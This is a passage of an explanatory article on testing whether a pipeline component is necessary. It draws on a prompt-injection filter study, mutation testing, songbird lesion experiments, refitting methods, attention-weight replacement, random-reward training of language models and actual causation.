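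The fallback reading gives the same result as a constant "malicious" verdict because BARBICAN treats an unavailable classifier as if it had returned "malicious". The fail-closed result is surprisingly close to that of a constant "benign" verdict, because one of BARBICAN's release rules also applies when there is no verdict. Without further detail, the statement "we disabled the stage and the filter failed closed" could therefore mean quite different things in different systems.

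All of these numbers are correct. An operator who plans to remove the stage should run the deletion that matches the planned configuration. To find out whether the classifier's judgement matters, a tester should use the constants. The constant "malicious" verdict changed 12 decisions, all for the better. When the class of stand-ins includes this constant, the loss in accuracy is negative, so the classifier was not necessary.

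The study is a preprint about one system, and its researchers chose which interventions to run on their own software. Their group's generator also produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. They released records of every run, which makes the numbers easier to check than most. When they ran the fail-closed deletion on a second computer, differences in hardware and software reversed 166 of the classifier's verdicts but changed only two of the filter's final decisions.

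### The limit on what a routed stage can change

The two constants changed 12 and 140 decisions, or 152 in total, and no other set of verdicts could have changed more than that total. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş derive this limit from how the filter handles verdicts. The filter blocks every input judged "malicious" and releases an input judged "benign" if the release rule permits it, otherwise blocking it too. Let B, the band, be the set of inputs that reach the stage, and let A be the part of B where the release rule permits release.

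1. Outside B, the stage gives no verdict, so changing its verdicts changes nothing.

2. Inside B but outside A, the filter blocks the input whatever the verdict is.

3. Any two versions of the stage can therefore lead to different decisions only on inputs in A. The constant "malicious" verdict blocks all of A, and the constant "benign" verdict releases all of it. Whatever the actual stage does with an input in A, it agrees with one constant and disagrees with the other. The decisions that change under the two constants therefore add up to the size of A, which is 12 + 140 = 152 for BARBICAN.

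4. Split A into its benign inputs, $A_b$, and its malicious inputs, $A_m$. Suppose the stage releases $r_b$ of the benign ones and $r_m$ of the malicious ones. Compared with the constant "malicious" verdict, it gains a correct decision for each benign input it releases and loses one for each malicious input it releases. Compared with the constant "benign" verdict, it gains one for each malicious input it blocks and loses one for each benign input it blocks. The two gains are

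$$G_{\text{mal}} = r_b - r_m, \qquad G_{\text{ben}} = (|A_m| - r_m) - (|A_b| - r_b)$$

The gain over the constant "malicious" verdict is at most $|A_b|$, and the gain over the constant "benign" verdict is at most $|A_m|$. The gain over the better constant is the smaller of the two gains, so

$$\min(G_{\text{mal}},\, G_{\text{ben}}) \le \min(|A_b|,\, |A_m|)$$

The right-hand side of the bound depends only on which inputs reach the stage and which of them the release rule covers, not on the classifier's accuracy.

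In the triage office, "urgent" corresponds to "malicious" and the routine queue to a release. Suppose 70 of the 100 borderline cases are truly urgent and 30 are routine. Only 20 files mention no deadline, so A contains 20 cases, 12 routine and 8 urgent. The other 80 cases go to the urgent queue whatever the second reader returns, which is correct for 62 of them. Suppose the second reader correctly sends 10 of the 12 routine cases in A to the routine queue, and wrongly sends 3 of the 8 urgent ones there.

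| Second reader | Borderline cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Actual model | 62 + 10 + 5 = 77 |
| Always "urgent" | 62 + 8 = 70 |
| Always "routine" | 62 + 12 = 74 |
| Perfect model | 62 + 20 = 82 |
| Switched off, all cases to the routine queue | 30 |
| Switched off, all cases to the urgent queue | 70 |

The actual model gets 3 more cases right than the better constant. A perfect model would get 8 more than that constant (the smaller of 12 and 8), so a better model could add at most 5 correct decisions. An office that switched the model off and sent its cases to the routine queue would measure a loss of 47 correct decisions, and might pay for a better model because of that result.

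For BARBICAN, none of the 152 inputs in A was benign, so the bound is zero and no classifier in that position could have made more correct decisions than the constant "malicious" verdict. The release rules left no room for improvement, although the band contained 237 benign inputs and someone who knew only the mix of traffic might have expected room for 237 more correct decisions. Finding this out took one extra run, with the verdict fixed to "benign".

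The bound rests on three assumptions. First, the release rules use only the verdict and not, for example, the classifier's confidence. Second, decisions outside the band do not depend on the stage. Third, the pipeline is stateless, meaning that its decision on one input cannot affect how it routes or judges a later one. A filter that blocked users after several refusals would break the third assumption, because one changed verdict could affect a user's later inputs anywhere in the pipeline. BARBICAN does keep a reputation score for each user, but the rule that uses it never fired in the unaltered run and changed at most one decision in the other runs on this stage.

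The bound also counts every mistake equally and covers only the effect of verdicts on decisions. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a case where the second limit matters in SafeHarness, a filter built by another group. SafeHarness flags an input as soon as a text pattern matches and only then passes it to a language model, so the model's verdict can never change the flag. But the model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, and a count of flags doesn't measure any benefit from the rewriting.

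### Repairing or upgrading the component

If the bound is right, a better classifier in BARBICAN's arbitration stage should hardly help. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could test this because the classifier had a fault. BARBICAN loaded its tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces before a language model processes it, with a setting meant for a different family of models. This inserted unknown symbols between words and lengthened one input from 29 pieces to 51.

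Correcting the setting raised the classifier's AUC from 0.392 to 0.855. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious input higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier was worse than guessing before the correction. But the whole filter detected slightly fewer malicious prompts after the correction, 10,043 instead of 10,084.

The repair made the classifier much better at ranking inputs but made the filter very slightly worse. The repaired classifier returned "benign" 2,747 times, up from 1,342. Almost all inputs in this band are malicious, so most benign verdicts are wrong even from a good classifier, and 93.3% of these were. Under the release rules, only 53 of them took effect, up from 12. All 53 were errors, because A contained no benign inputs.

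Because 0.855 still leaves room for improvement, the researchers also put Prompt Guard 2, a stronger publicly available classifier, into the arbitration stage. Its AUC on the band was 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original on the same computer, but only 16 decisions changed. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 202 inputs as benign, and the filter blocked all of them anyway. When the researchers put the same classifier into the earlier semantic stage instead, 1,015 decisions changed, 577 for the better and 438 for the worse. The semantic stage helps decide which inputs go where, so its scores can affect the outcome in many more ways.

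The unusual mix of traffic doesn't fully explain these results. On a separate set of prompts, where only about 44% of the band was malicious, Prompt Guard 2 correctly returned "benign" for 114 inputs in the band, but no decisions changed because the release rules still blocked all of them.

The bound limits how much a better classifier can improve the results, but such a classifier can still make some decisions worse. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the semantic stage, adding it to the arbitration stage changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. Changing the earlier stage had changed which verdicts the release rules let through. A depends on the whole configuration, so a tester has to measure it again after changing any other part.

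Other pipelines show the same dependence on position. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a three-step image-captioning system. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote candidate captions from those words, and a reranker picked one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output and fed the corrections back into the system. Workers judged 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the detector alone raised this share to 68.0%, the language model alone to 59.3%, the reranker alone to 73.6%, and all three together to 86.9%. Correcting the reranker therefore helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most.

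The reranker can only choose from the captions it receives, a limit much like the bound on a routed stage. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the top ten, so no reranker could have helped with those. Some corrections made captions worse. When workers corrected only the detector's verbs, the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%. In one example, they removed a wrong word from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model treated such a bear as unlikely and produced a caption about a person.

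A component can also improve by its own measure but get worse at what the pipeline needs. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) replaced the part of a car-detection system that estimates distance from a pair of images. The new version lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's average precision (out of 100) fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after they retrained the detector to suit the new version. With the true distances, the detector reached 68.06, so better estimates could have helped a great deal. The new version was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

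That can't be why Prompt Guard 2 failed to help in BARBICAN's arbitration stage, since Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found it much better than the original classifier on the inputs that reach the stage.

### A routed stage that earns its place

To see what happens when a stage has more room to affect the results, the researchers simulated a second filter using saved scores from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Llama Guard 3. Of the 25,000 prompts, 3,541 were uncertain, and 47.75% of those were malicious. The release rule covered 2,009 of the uncertain prompts, 1,231 benign and 778 malicious.

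Here the arbitrating classifier, Llama Guard 3, made 972 more correct decisions than a constant "malicious" verdict and 519 more than a constant "benign" verdict. A perfect classifier would have made 778 more than the better constant, "benign", so Llama Guard 3 achieved two-thirds of the possible gain. Fail-open deletion changed 2,253 decisions, while substituting the constant "malicious" and "benign" verdicts changed 1,288 and 721 respectively, so a tester would have called the stage important by either method.

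The researchers then moved the band to different ranges of the router's scores, which changed the share of malicious inputs in it. Where that share was 97% or more, even a perfect classifier could have gained at most 80 decisions out of 3,000 over the better constant answer. ProtectAI v2, a third public classifier, had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98 on these bands and gained 31 to 52 decisions after the researchers reset its threshold for each band. With its usual threshold and the widest release rule, it lost several hundred decisions, because a threshold that suits ordinary traffic produces too many "benign" verdicts when almost every input is malicious.

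The simulation also shows that deletion doesn't always exaggerate a component's effect. When the release rule covered only a tenth of the band, fail-open deletion changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution. When the rule covered the whole band, deletion changed 0.24 to 0.68 times as many. A tester therefore can't correct a deletion result by reducing it by a fixed proportion.

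This filter has only been simulated and has never handled live traffic. Moving the band changes both the kind of prompts in it and the share that are malicious. The simulation produced balanced bands only when it included prompts from the group's own generator.

### Constant verdicts as a software test

Fixing a component's answer has a close precedent in mutation testing, where programmers deliberately alter a program and check whether any of its tests fail on the altered version, called a mutant. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) proposed an extreme form, which removes all the logic of a method (a named block of code) and leaves only a fixed return value. It makes two mutants with different return values, because a single value might happen to be the one the tests check for. For a method that returns true or false, one mutant always returns true and the other always returns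 false. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) notes that this needs far fewer mutants than altering single instructions, but finds weaknesses less precisely.

A method is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass when all its logic is removed. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) found such methods in all 21 Java projects they studied. A method can be pseudo-tested because the tests are too weak or because it does nothing anyone cares about. The researchers reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who considered only 30 worth more testing.

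Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş apply the idea to a whole stage, with the benchmark in the role of the tests. They propose an automatic check that runs whenever someone changes the code:

1. Run the pipeline normally and again with the stage's verdict fixed to "benign". The band inputs that the second run releases make up A.

2. Work out the result of a constant "malicious" verdict by blocking the whole band, which needs no further run.

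3. Check whether the stage is significantly better than each constant, using McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where exactly one of two versions is right.

4. If A contains at least 25 benign inputs, draw random verdicts at the stage's own rate, many times over, and check that the stage beats nearly all of these random mutants.

5. Reject the change if the stage fails any of these comparisons, unless the developers have declared it redundant.

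To test the check, they planted four faults in the simulated filter. One reversed the order of the classifier's scores, one replaced most of the signal with noise, one stopped "benign" verdicts from ever taking effect, and one shifted the threshold. They compared the check with two common alternatives: a test for a significant drop in overall accuracy, and a monitor of the classifier's AUC on its band. These are the totals over 42 positions of the band that they had not used to tune the check:

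| Planted fault | Caught by the proposed check | Caught by the accuracy test | Caught by the AUC monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scores | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Noisy scores | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| "Benign" verdicts never take effect | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Shifted threshold | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The proposed check is the only one that reliably detects when a working classifier's verdicts no longer matter. The AUC monitor can't detect this fault, because the classifier is unchanged. For faults in the classifier, the AUC monitor is better and simpler. The proposed check missed seven of the 15 shifted thresholds that significantly reduced accuracy, because the stage still beat both constants.

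The researchers report no false alarms, but they counted only alarms about stages that beat both constants. At 25 of the 42 positions, the check flagged the stage before anyone had planted a fault, because the stage didn't significantly beat a constant. Those flags were correct by the check's standard, but a team using the check on a pipeline with such a stage would still have to declare the stage redundant or redesign the pipeline before accepting any change.

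They also ran the check on six versions from BARBICAN's history, using the same classifier file throughout because the older files were missing. In the version that introduced the tokenizer fault, 3,309 benign inputs were releasable, and the stage did no better than random verdicts on the check. The developers then removed benchmark entries from a memory of known attacks that the filter consults. The band shrank from 18,829 inputs to 7,453, the malicious share rose from 60.5% to 96.8%, and the number of releasable benign inputs fell to zero. In every version after that, including the one with the repaired tokenizer, the stage did no better on the check than a constant "malicious" verdict.

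## Letting the rest of the system adapt to the replacement

In most of the tests described so far, the other parts of the pipeline had been built or trained to work with the original component and were left unchanged. Refitting means retraining or retuning those parts after installing the replacement, and it can reverse the result of a test.

### Songbirds with and without one brain region

In an example from neuroscience, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied the brain region Nif in adult male zebra finches. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. An adult male repeats one learned song with its syllables in a fixed order, so the researchers could precisely measure any damage to the song.

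They put Nif out of action in two ways, with five birds in each group:

- **Temporary silencing.** They injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like the first attempts of a young bird or the song of an adult without HVC.
- **Permanent lesion.** They destroyed Nif with a toxin. When the birds started singing again two days after surgery, their songs were similar to the ones from before.

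The same dose of muscimol injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

The lesion experiment shows that a finch can sing properly without Nif, although the silencing experiment alone would suggest otherwise. But the lesioned birds were silent just when a deficit might have appeared. To study this period, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current while recording from HVC in freely moving birds. In four of the 11 birds, the current destroyed more than 80% of the region. HVC's resting activity dropped immediately in these four and recovered over the following hours. They started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of these early songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the song was reliably back to normal. By the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from the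 original by no more than normal drift.

Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery by homeostatic regulation, the tendency of neurons to return to their usual level of activity after their input changes. On this account, HVC can produce the song's pattern by itself but is adjusted to receiving excitation from Nif. When that excitation stops, many HVC neurons no longer reach their firing threshold. Over the next hours and days they become more excitable, and the song returns. The researchers simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without Nif's input, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early, and lowering the neurons' thresholds restored it. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often after a lesion, as the simulation predicted, though the researchers can't exclude other mechanisms.

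They found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats with permanent lesions there performed it normally when first tested five to ten days later. These rats had not practised in the meantime, so they had not relearned it.

Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour depends on its activity but not on any essential information from it, and instructive if it contributes information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song. In a decision pipeline, the closest counterpart to a permissive region is a component that a well-chosen constant could replace.

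Recovery can have other causes and take much longer. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes two brain regions that control eye movements, where destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit because the other can take over. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, zebra finches whose inhibitory HVC neurons had been permanently muted sang almost normally for a day or two. By day ten their songs no longer resembled the originals, and the songs recovered only later. A test on day one or day ten would have given the wrong idea of the long-term result. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, says in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that any manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

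Hu and colleagues apply the finch result to language models. When someone removes an attention head, later components can partly compensate within the same run, without any change to the model's weights. A trained network doesn't recover over the following days as a finch does, so the tester has to retrain it.

### Two questions and four results

A replacement test without refitting asks whether this trained system needs the component now. A test with refitting asks whether a system trained for the task would need it at all. Let θ stand for the settings of all the other parts and θ₀ for their current values, and let V(θ, c) be the outcome with the component c in place. The two losses are

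$$L_{\text{now}} = V(\theta_0, c) - \max_{s \in S} V(\theta_0, s)$$

$$L_{\text{task}} = \max_{\theta} V(\theta, c) - \max_{\theta,\, s \in S} V(\theta, s)$$

Comparing each loss with the tolerance gives four combinations:

| Without refitting | With refitting | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome lost | Outcome lost | The component supplies something that neither the stand-ins nor the retrained parts could |
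| Outcome lost | Outcome kept | This system relies on the component, but the task can be done without it |
| Outcome kept | Outcome kept | Neither this system nor the task needs the component |
| Outcome kept | Outcome lost | The original gained more from the refit, or the retraining went wrong |

The finches and the triage pipeline with the unconverted keyword count both fall in the second row. The pipeline got only 620 cases right. Changing a single number, the threshold, by lowering it to suit the smaller scale of the counts raises that to 895.

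The last row can occur because adapting the rest of the system may improve the original more than the replacement. Suppose the office retunes its threshold separately for each scorer. The keyword count goes from 895 to 904 correct decisions, and the language model from 900 to 918. The loss grows from 5 to 14, which exceeds the office's tolerance of 10. Retuning could always keep the old threshold, so if the keyword count had instead dropped to 880, the tester should suspect a problem with the retuning, such as using too few cases.

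The starting point of the refit also matters. An adult finch can sing without Nif, but Otchy and colleagues note that young birds need it to learn a song by imitation. Similarly, parts retrained from their current weights keep whatever they learned while working with the original component. Only training from scratch shows whether the system could have learned the task without that component, and the result applies only to the architecture and training method used.

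### Shuffling a variable or refitting without it

Statisticians meet the same problem when they measure how much a predictive model needs one of its input variables. A popular method shuffles the variable's values across cases and checks how much worse the existing model predicts. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, argue that this misleads when variables are correlated. Shuffling floor area in a table of homes can produce an eight-room house of 30 square metres. The training data contained no such house, so the model's error depends on how it extrapolates. The paper found that with flexible models such as random forests and neural networks, shuffling can rank correlated variables too high.

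Even without wild extrapolation, shuffling and refitting give different answers. Take an outcome $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Suppose a linear model has learned the right coefficients. The increase in its mean squared error depends on how the tester removes $X_1$:

- If the tester shuffles $X_1$, the error grows by the mean of $(X_1 - X_1')^2$, where $X_1'$ is the value from another case. That is 2.
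- If the tester replaces $X_1$ with its mean, the error grows by the variance of $X_1$, which is 1.
- If the tester drops $X_1$ and refits, the new model estimates it from $X_2$ as $\rho X_2$. The error grows by $1 - \rho^2$, which is 0.19 for ρ = 0.9.

So shuffling makes $X_1$ look more than ten times as important as refitting does. Both numbers are correct. The error will grow by 2 if the source of $X_1$ fails and the software fills in values from other cases, but by 0.19 if the owner refits the model without $X_1$ before they stop collecting it. Hooker and colleagues recommend methods that fit at least one more model, such as dropping or permuting the variable and then retraining.

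Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*, turn refitting into a statistical test called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On one half, fit the model with all the variables, and fit it again without variable j. Call the two fitted models $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\mu_{-j}$.
3. On each case in the other half, compute how much larger the error is without the variable:

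$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$$

4. Test whether the median of these differences is above zero, or compute a confidence interval for it.

The test compares the two models on fresh cases, so it does not assume that either is correct, and its result applies to these two fitted models rather than the best possible ones. The importance score of Williamson and colleagues does describe the best possible models. The variable counts as necessary only if the whole confidence interval lies above the tolerance.

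Remove-and-retrain tests apply the idea to images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) tested methods meant to find the pixels an image classifier relies on. Hooker and colleagues replaced the supposedly most important pixels with a constant in both the training and the test images, then trained a new classifier. If the method had found the important pixels, the new classifier should do badly. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Retraining made a large difference. The original classifier was almost useless on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random, but a classifier trained on such images still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with about 77% on intact images.

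However, retraining can open a new loophole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area can reveal what is in the picture. If a method blanks out exactly the outline of a bird, the retrained classifier can learn to recognise that outline from the positions of the blank pixels, even though their constant values carry no information.

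### Replacing attention weights

Attention weights determine how much each word contributes when a network combines information from a text. In the late 2010s, many researchers displayed them as explanations of what a model had relied on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on networks that read a text in both directions, average the resulting word representations using attention weights, and classify the average. They shuffled the weights among the words and left everything else unchanged. On many texts the prediction hardly changed. They also searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same prediction, and often found them. One exception was a task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where particular words were strong evidence.

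Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that one should first check whether the attention weights help with the task at all. They gave every word the same weight and retrained the rest of the network with those weights fixed. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights, network retrained |
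|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia (hospital notes) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention is unnecessary for the last three at a tolerance of one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains a prediction, since the network barely needs attention on them. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, with no guarantee that any trained model would produce them.

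The losses are small partly because the network has already mixed information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used a simpler network that processes each word separately, it performed considerably better with weights taken from the original model than with equal weights. The need for good attention weights therefore depended on what the rest of the network could do.

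In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) extended the test to pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which use attention in every layer. They replaced each attention matrix with its average over many inputs, so the weights no longer depended on the text. For both the original and the altered version, they froze the pretrained model and trained only a small classifier on top. Across six tasks, replacing all the matrices lowered performance by an average of 8% relative to the original. Replacing half of them lowered it little or not at all. Performance fell more for the better models, which suggests they made more use of attention.

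This refit was partial because the classifier could adapt but the layers between could not. *FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) had gone further by training a model from scratch with a fixed mathematical transform in place of attention. It reached 92–97% of BERT's accuracy on a standard collection of language tasks. Those tasks mostly involve classifying short texts, so the result is weak evidence about generating long ones. In *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with random, fixed attention scores and found limits to such replacements. They concluded that attention is largely responsible for reasoning about information in the prompt, while the feed-forward blocks are more responsible for storing knowledge.

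### Random rewards in place of correct ones

Testing a replacement for part of the training process always involves refitting the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems with known answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. One can test whether the rewards have to be correct by training the model again with different rewards.

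Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before the training it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Here is how much it gained from 300 steps of training with each reward:

| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
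| Those matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A random half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

So a random reward came within 8 points of the correct one, but not on other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with random or wrong rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

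Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen2.5-Math gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it had no way to run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of answers. An even simpler replacement, making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", raised its score by 15 points, over half the gain from correct rewards. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

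It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a useful habit. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so random rewards should push equally in both directions. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update may change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.5 can't go above 0.6, but one at 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones and may reinforce what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains did not reappear within 650 steps, although repeated runs with different random seeds went up or down by chance.

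*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered a different explanation, which was that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any. The researchers then trained and tested the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic that it can't have memorised. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. Random rewards made training unstable, with little or no gain.

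The memorisation result is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for this model. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about why random rewards help. Long sums are new to the model, but they also differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses while the random reward was all or nothing. AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended, is closer to the original task. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards on it, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But the contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 points.

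Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. Clipping makes the model's answers more predictable, but this alone doesn't guarantee better ones. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math models can't explain. Their experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500. They cite opposing work by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

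*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, leaves the question open and notes that these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the training text matters too. When a model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. Shao and colleagues themselves write in a revised abstract of February 2026 that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The experiments therefore show that one model can reach a high score on one older benchmark without correct rewards, but not that a model can learn new mathematics without them.

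### The costs of refitting and how much is fair

Refitting multiplies the work, since applying LOCO to 50 variables requires fitting 51 models. For a large language model, even one retraining from scratch may be infeasible. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster method, which starts from the full model and estimates how its weights would change, instead of training a new network for each variable. Another option is to refit only the parts closest to the replacement, as Hassid and colleagues did with their classifier. For the triage office, retuning the threshold takes almost no effort and may be the only adjustment it would make in practice.

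Retraining also adds noise. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, so a small drop in performance after retraining once may be due to chance. The tester should retrain both versions of the pipeline several times and compare their average performance, taking the spread into account.

With enough refitting, another part of the pipeline may start doing the replaced component's job. If the office replaces its scorer with a keyword count and then retrains the retriever until it fetches only records with the right decision, the pipeline may do as well as before, but a large model, now the retriever, is still judging the cases. To claim that the simpler system is enough, the tester has to measure the size and compute use of the whole pipeline after the refit.

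How much retuning is fair depends on the claim. If the office wants to know which scorer is better for its task, both should be retuned with the same data, number of attempts and amount of computing. In the threshold example, the retuned keyword count makes 4 more correct decisions than the untouched language model, but 14 fewer than the retuned one. But if the office will keep its current system unless a cheap alternative matches it, the right comparison is with the untouched language model, since that is the current system.

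The starting score needs to be measured just as carefully. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, a fixed wrapper around each question, substantially lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already reached without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and argue that the papers' scores were too low. They suggest that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training.

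The tester should also decide in advance when to stop retraining. A stand-in that fails after 100 training steps may succeed after 1,000, just as a finch that sings badly an hour after the lesion sings normally two days later. Plotting the loss against the amount of retraining shows whether the loss is still falling. If it is, and the original has stopped improving, the tester can report only an upper bound on the loss that would remain after a full refit.

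## Components that back each other up

Replacing components one at a time can miss an important job, because another component may do it when the first one can't. Suppose an office uses a pipeline to answer staff questions about its rules. One retriever searches the rulebook by keyword, another searches by meaning, and a language model writes an answer from what they return. To test a retriever, the tester replaces its output with an empty result.

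| Working retrievers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Keyword search only | 0.89 |
| Meaning search only | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.55 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, neither retriever is necessary. But an office that dropped both because of these results would lose 0.35. The definition of necessity therefore has to cover groups as well as single components. A group is necessary when even the best combination of stand-ins for its members loses more than the tolerance, as is the case for this pair of retrievers.

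### Overdetermination and preemption

In overdetermination, two causes act and each would have been enough alone. In preemption, one cause acts, and another would have produced the same effect in its absence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates both with a standard philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, they overdetermine the breaking. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken if Suzy had not thrown her rock.

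If the pipeline always calls both retrievers and both find the right rule, they overdetermine the answer. If it calls the meaning search only when the keyword search finds nothing, a successful keyword search preempts the meaning search.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, that can handle such cases. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, restate it as a general framework with four conditions. Applied to a component's output and a decision, they are:

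1. The output and the decision both occurred.
2. Some other output would have allowed a different decision, with a chosen set of other components held at the values they actually had. This set can be empty.
3. The actual output, with the same components held fixed, is enough for the decision.
4. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first three conditions.

Suppose the keyword search found the rule needed to answer a question, so the meaning search never ran. If the tester only empties the keyword result, the meaning search runs and finds the rule, and the answer stays right. The tester therefore keeps the meaning search's result empty, as it was in the original run, while emptying the keyword result. The answer is now wrong, so the keyword result was an actual cause of the right answer.

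Now suppose both searches ran and both found the rule. Emptying the other search's result while holding the meaning search at its actual output leaves the answer correct, because that output contains the rule. Only emptying both results makes the answer wrong, so the pair is the cause and each search is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version of the definition also lets the tester hold the other component at a value it did not have, within limits. Under that version, each search is a cause by itself.

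The second condition requires only one alternative output that matters, so an actual cause is closer to a causally involved component than to a necessary one. Chuck and colleagues object that this counts too many things as causes. In their example, a robot pushes a block forward while an obstacle stands far behind it. The obstacle's position counts as a cause of the successful push because the obstacle could have stood in the way. They propose learning in which situations the outcome doesn't depend on the obstacle, and not counting it as a cause in those situations. In a replacement test, the tester has to state which stand-ins count, which serves a similar purpose.

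### Sharing out credit with Shapley values

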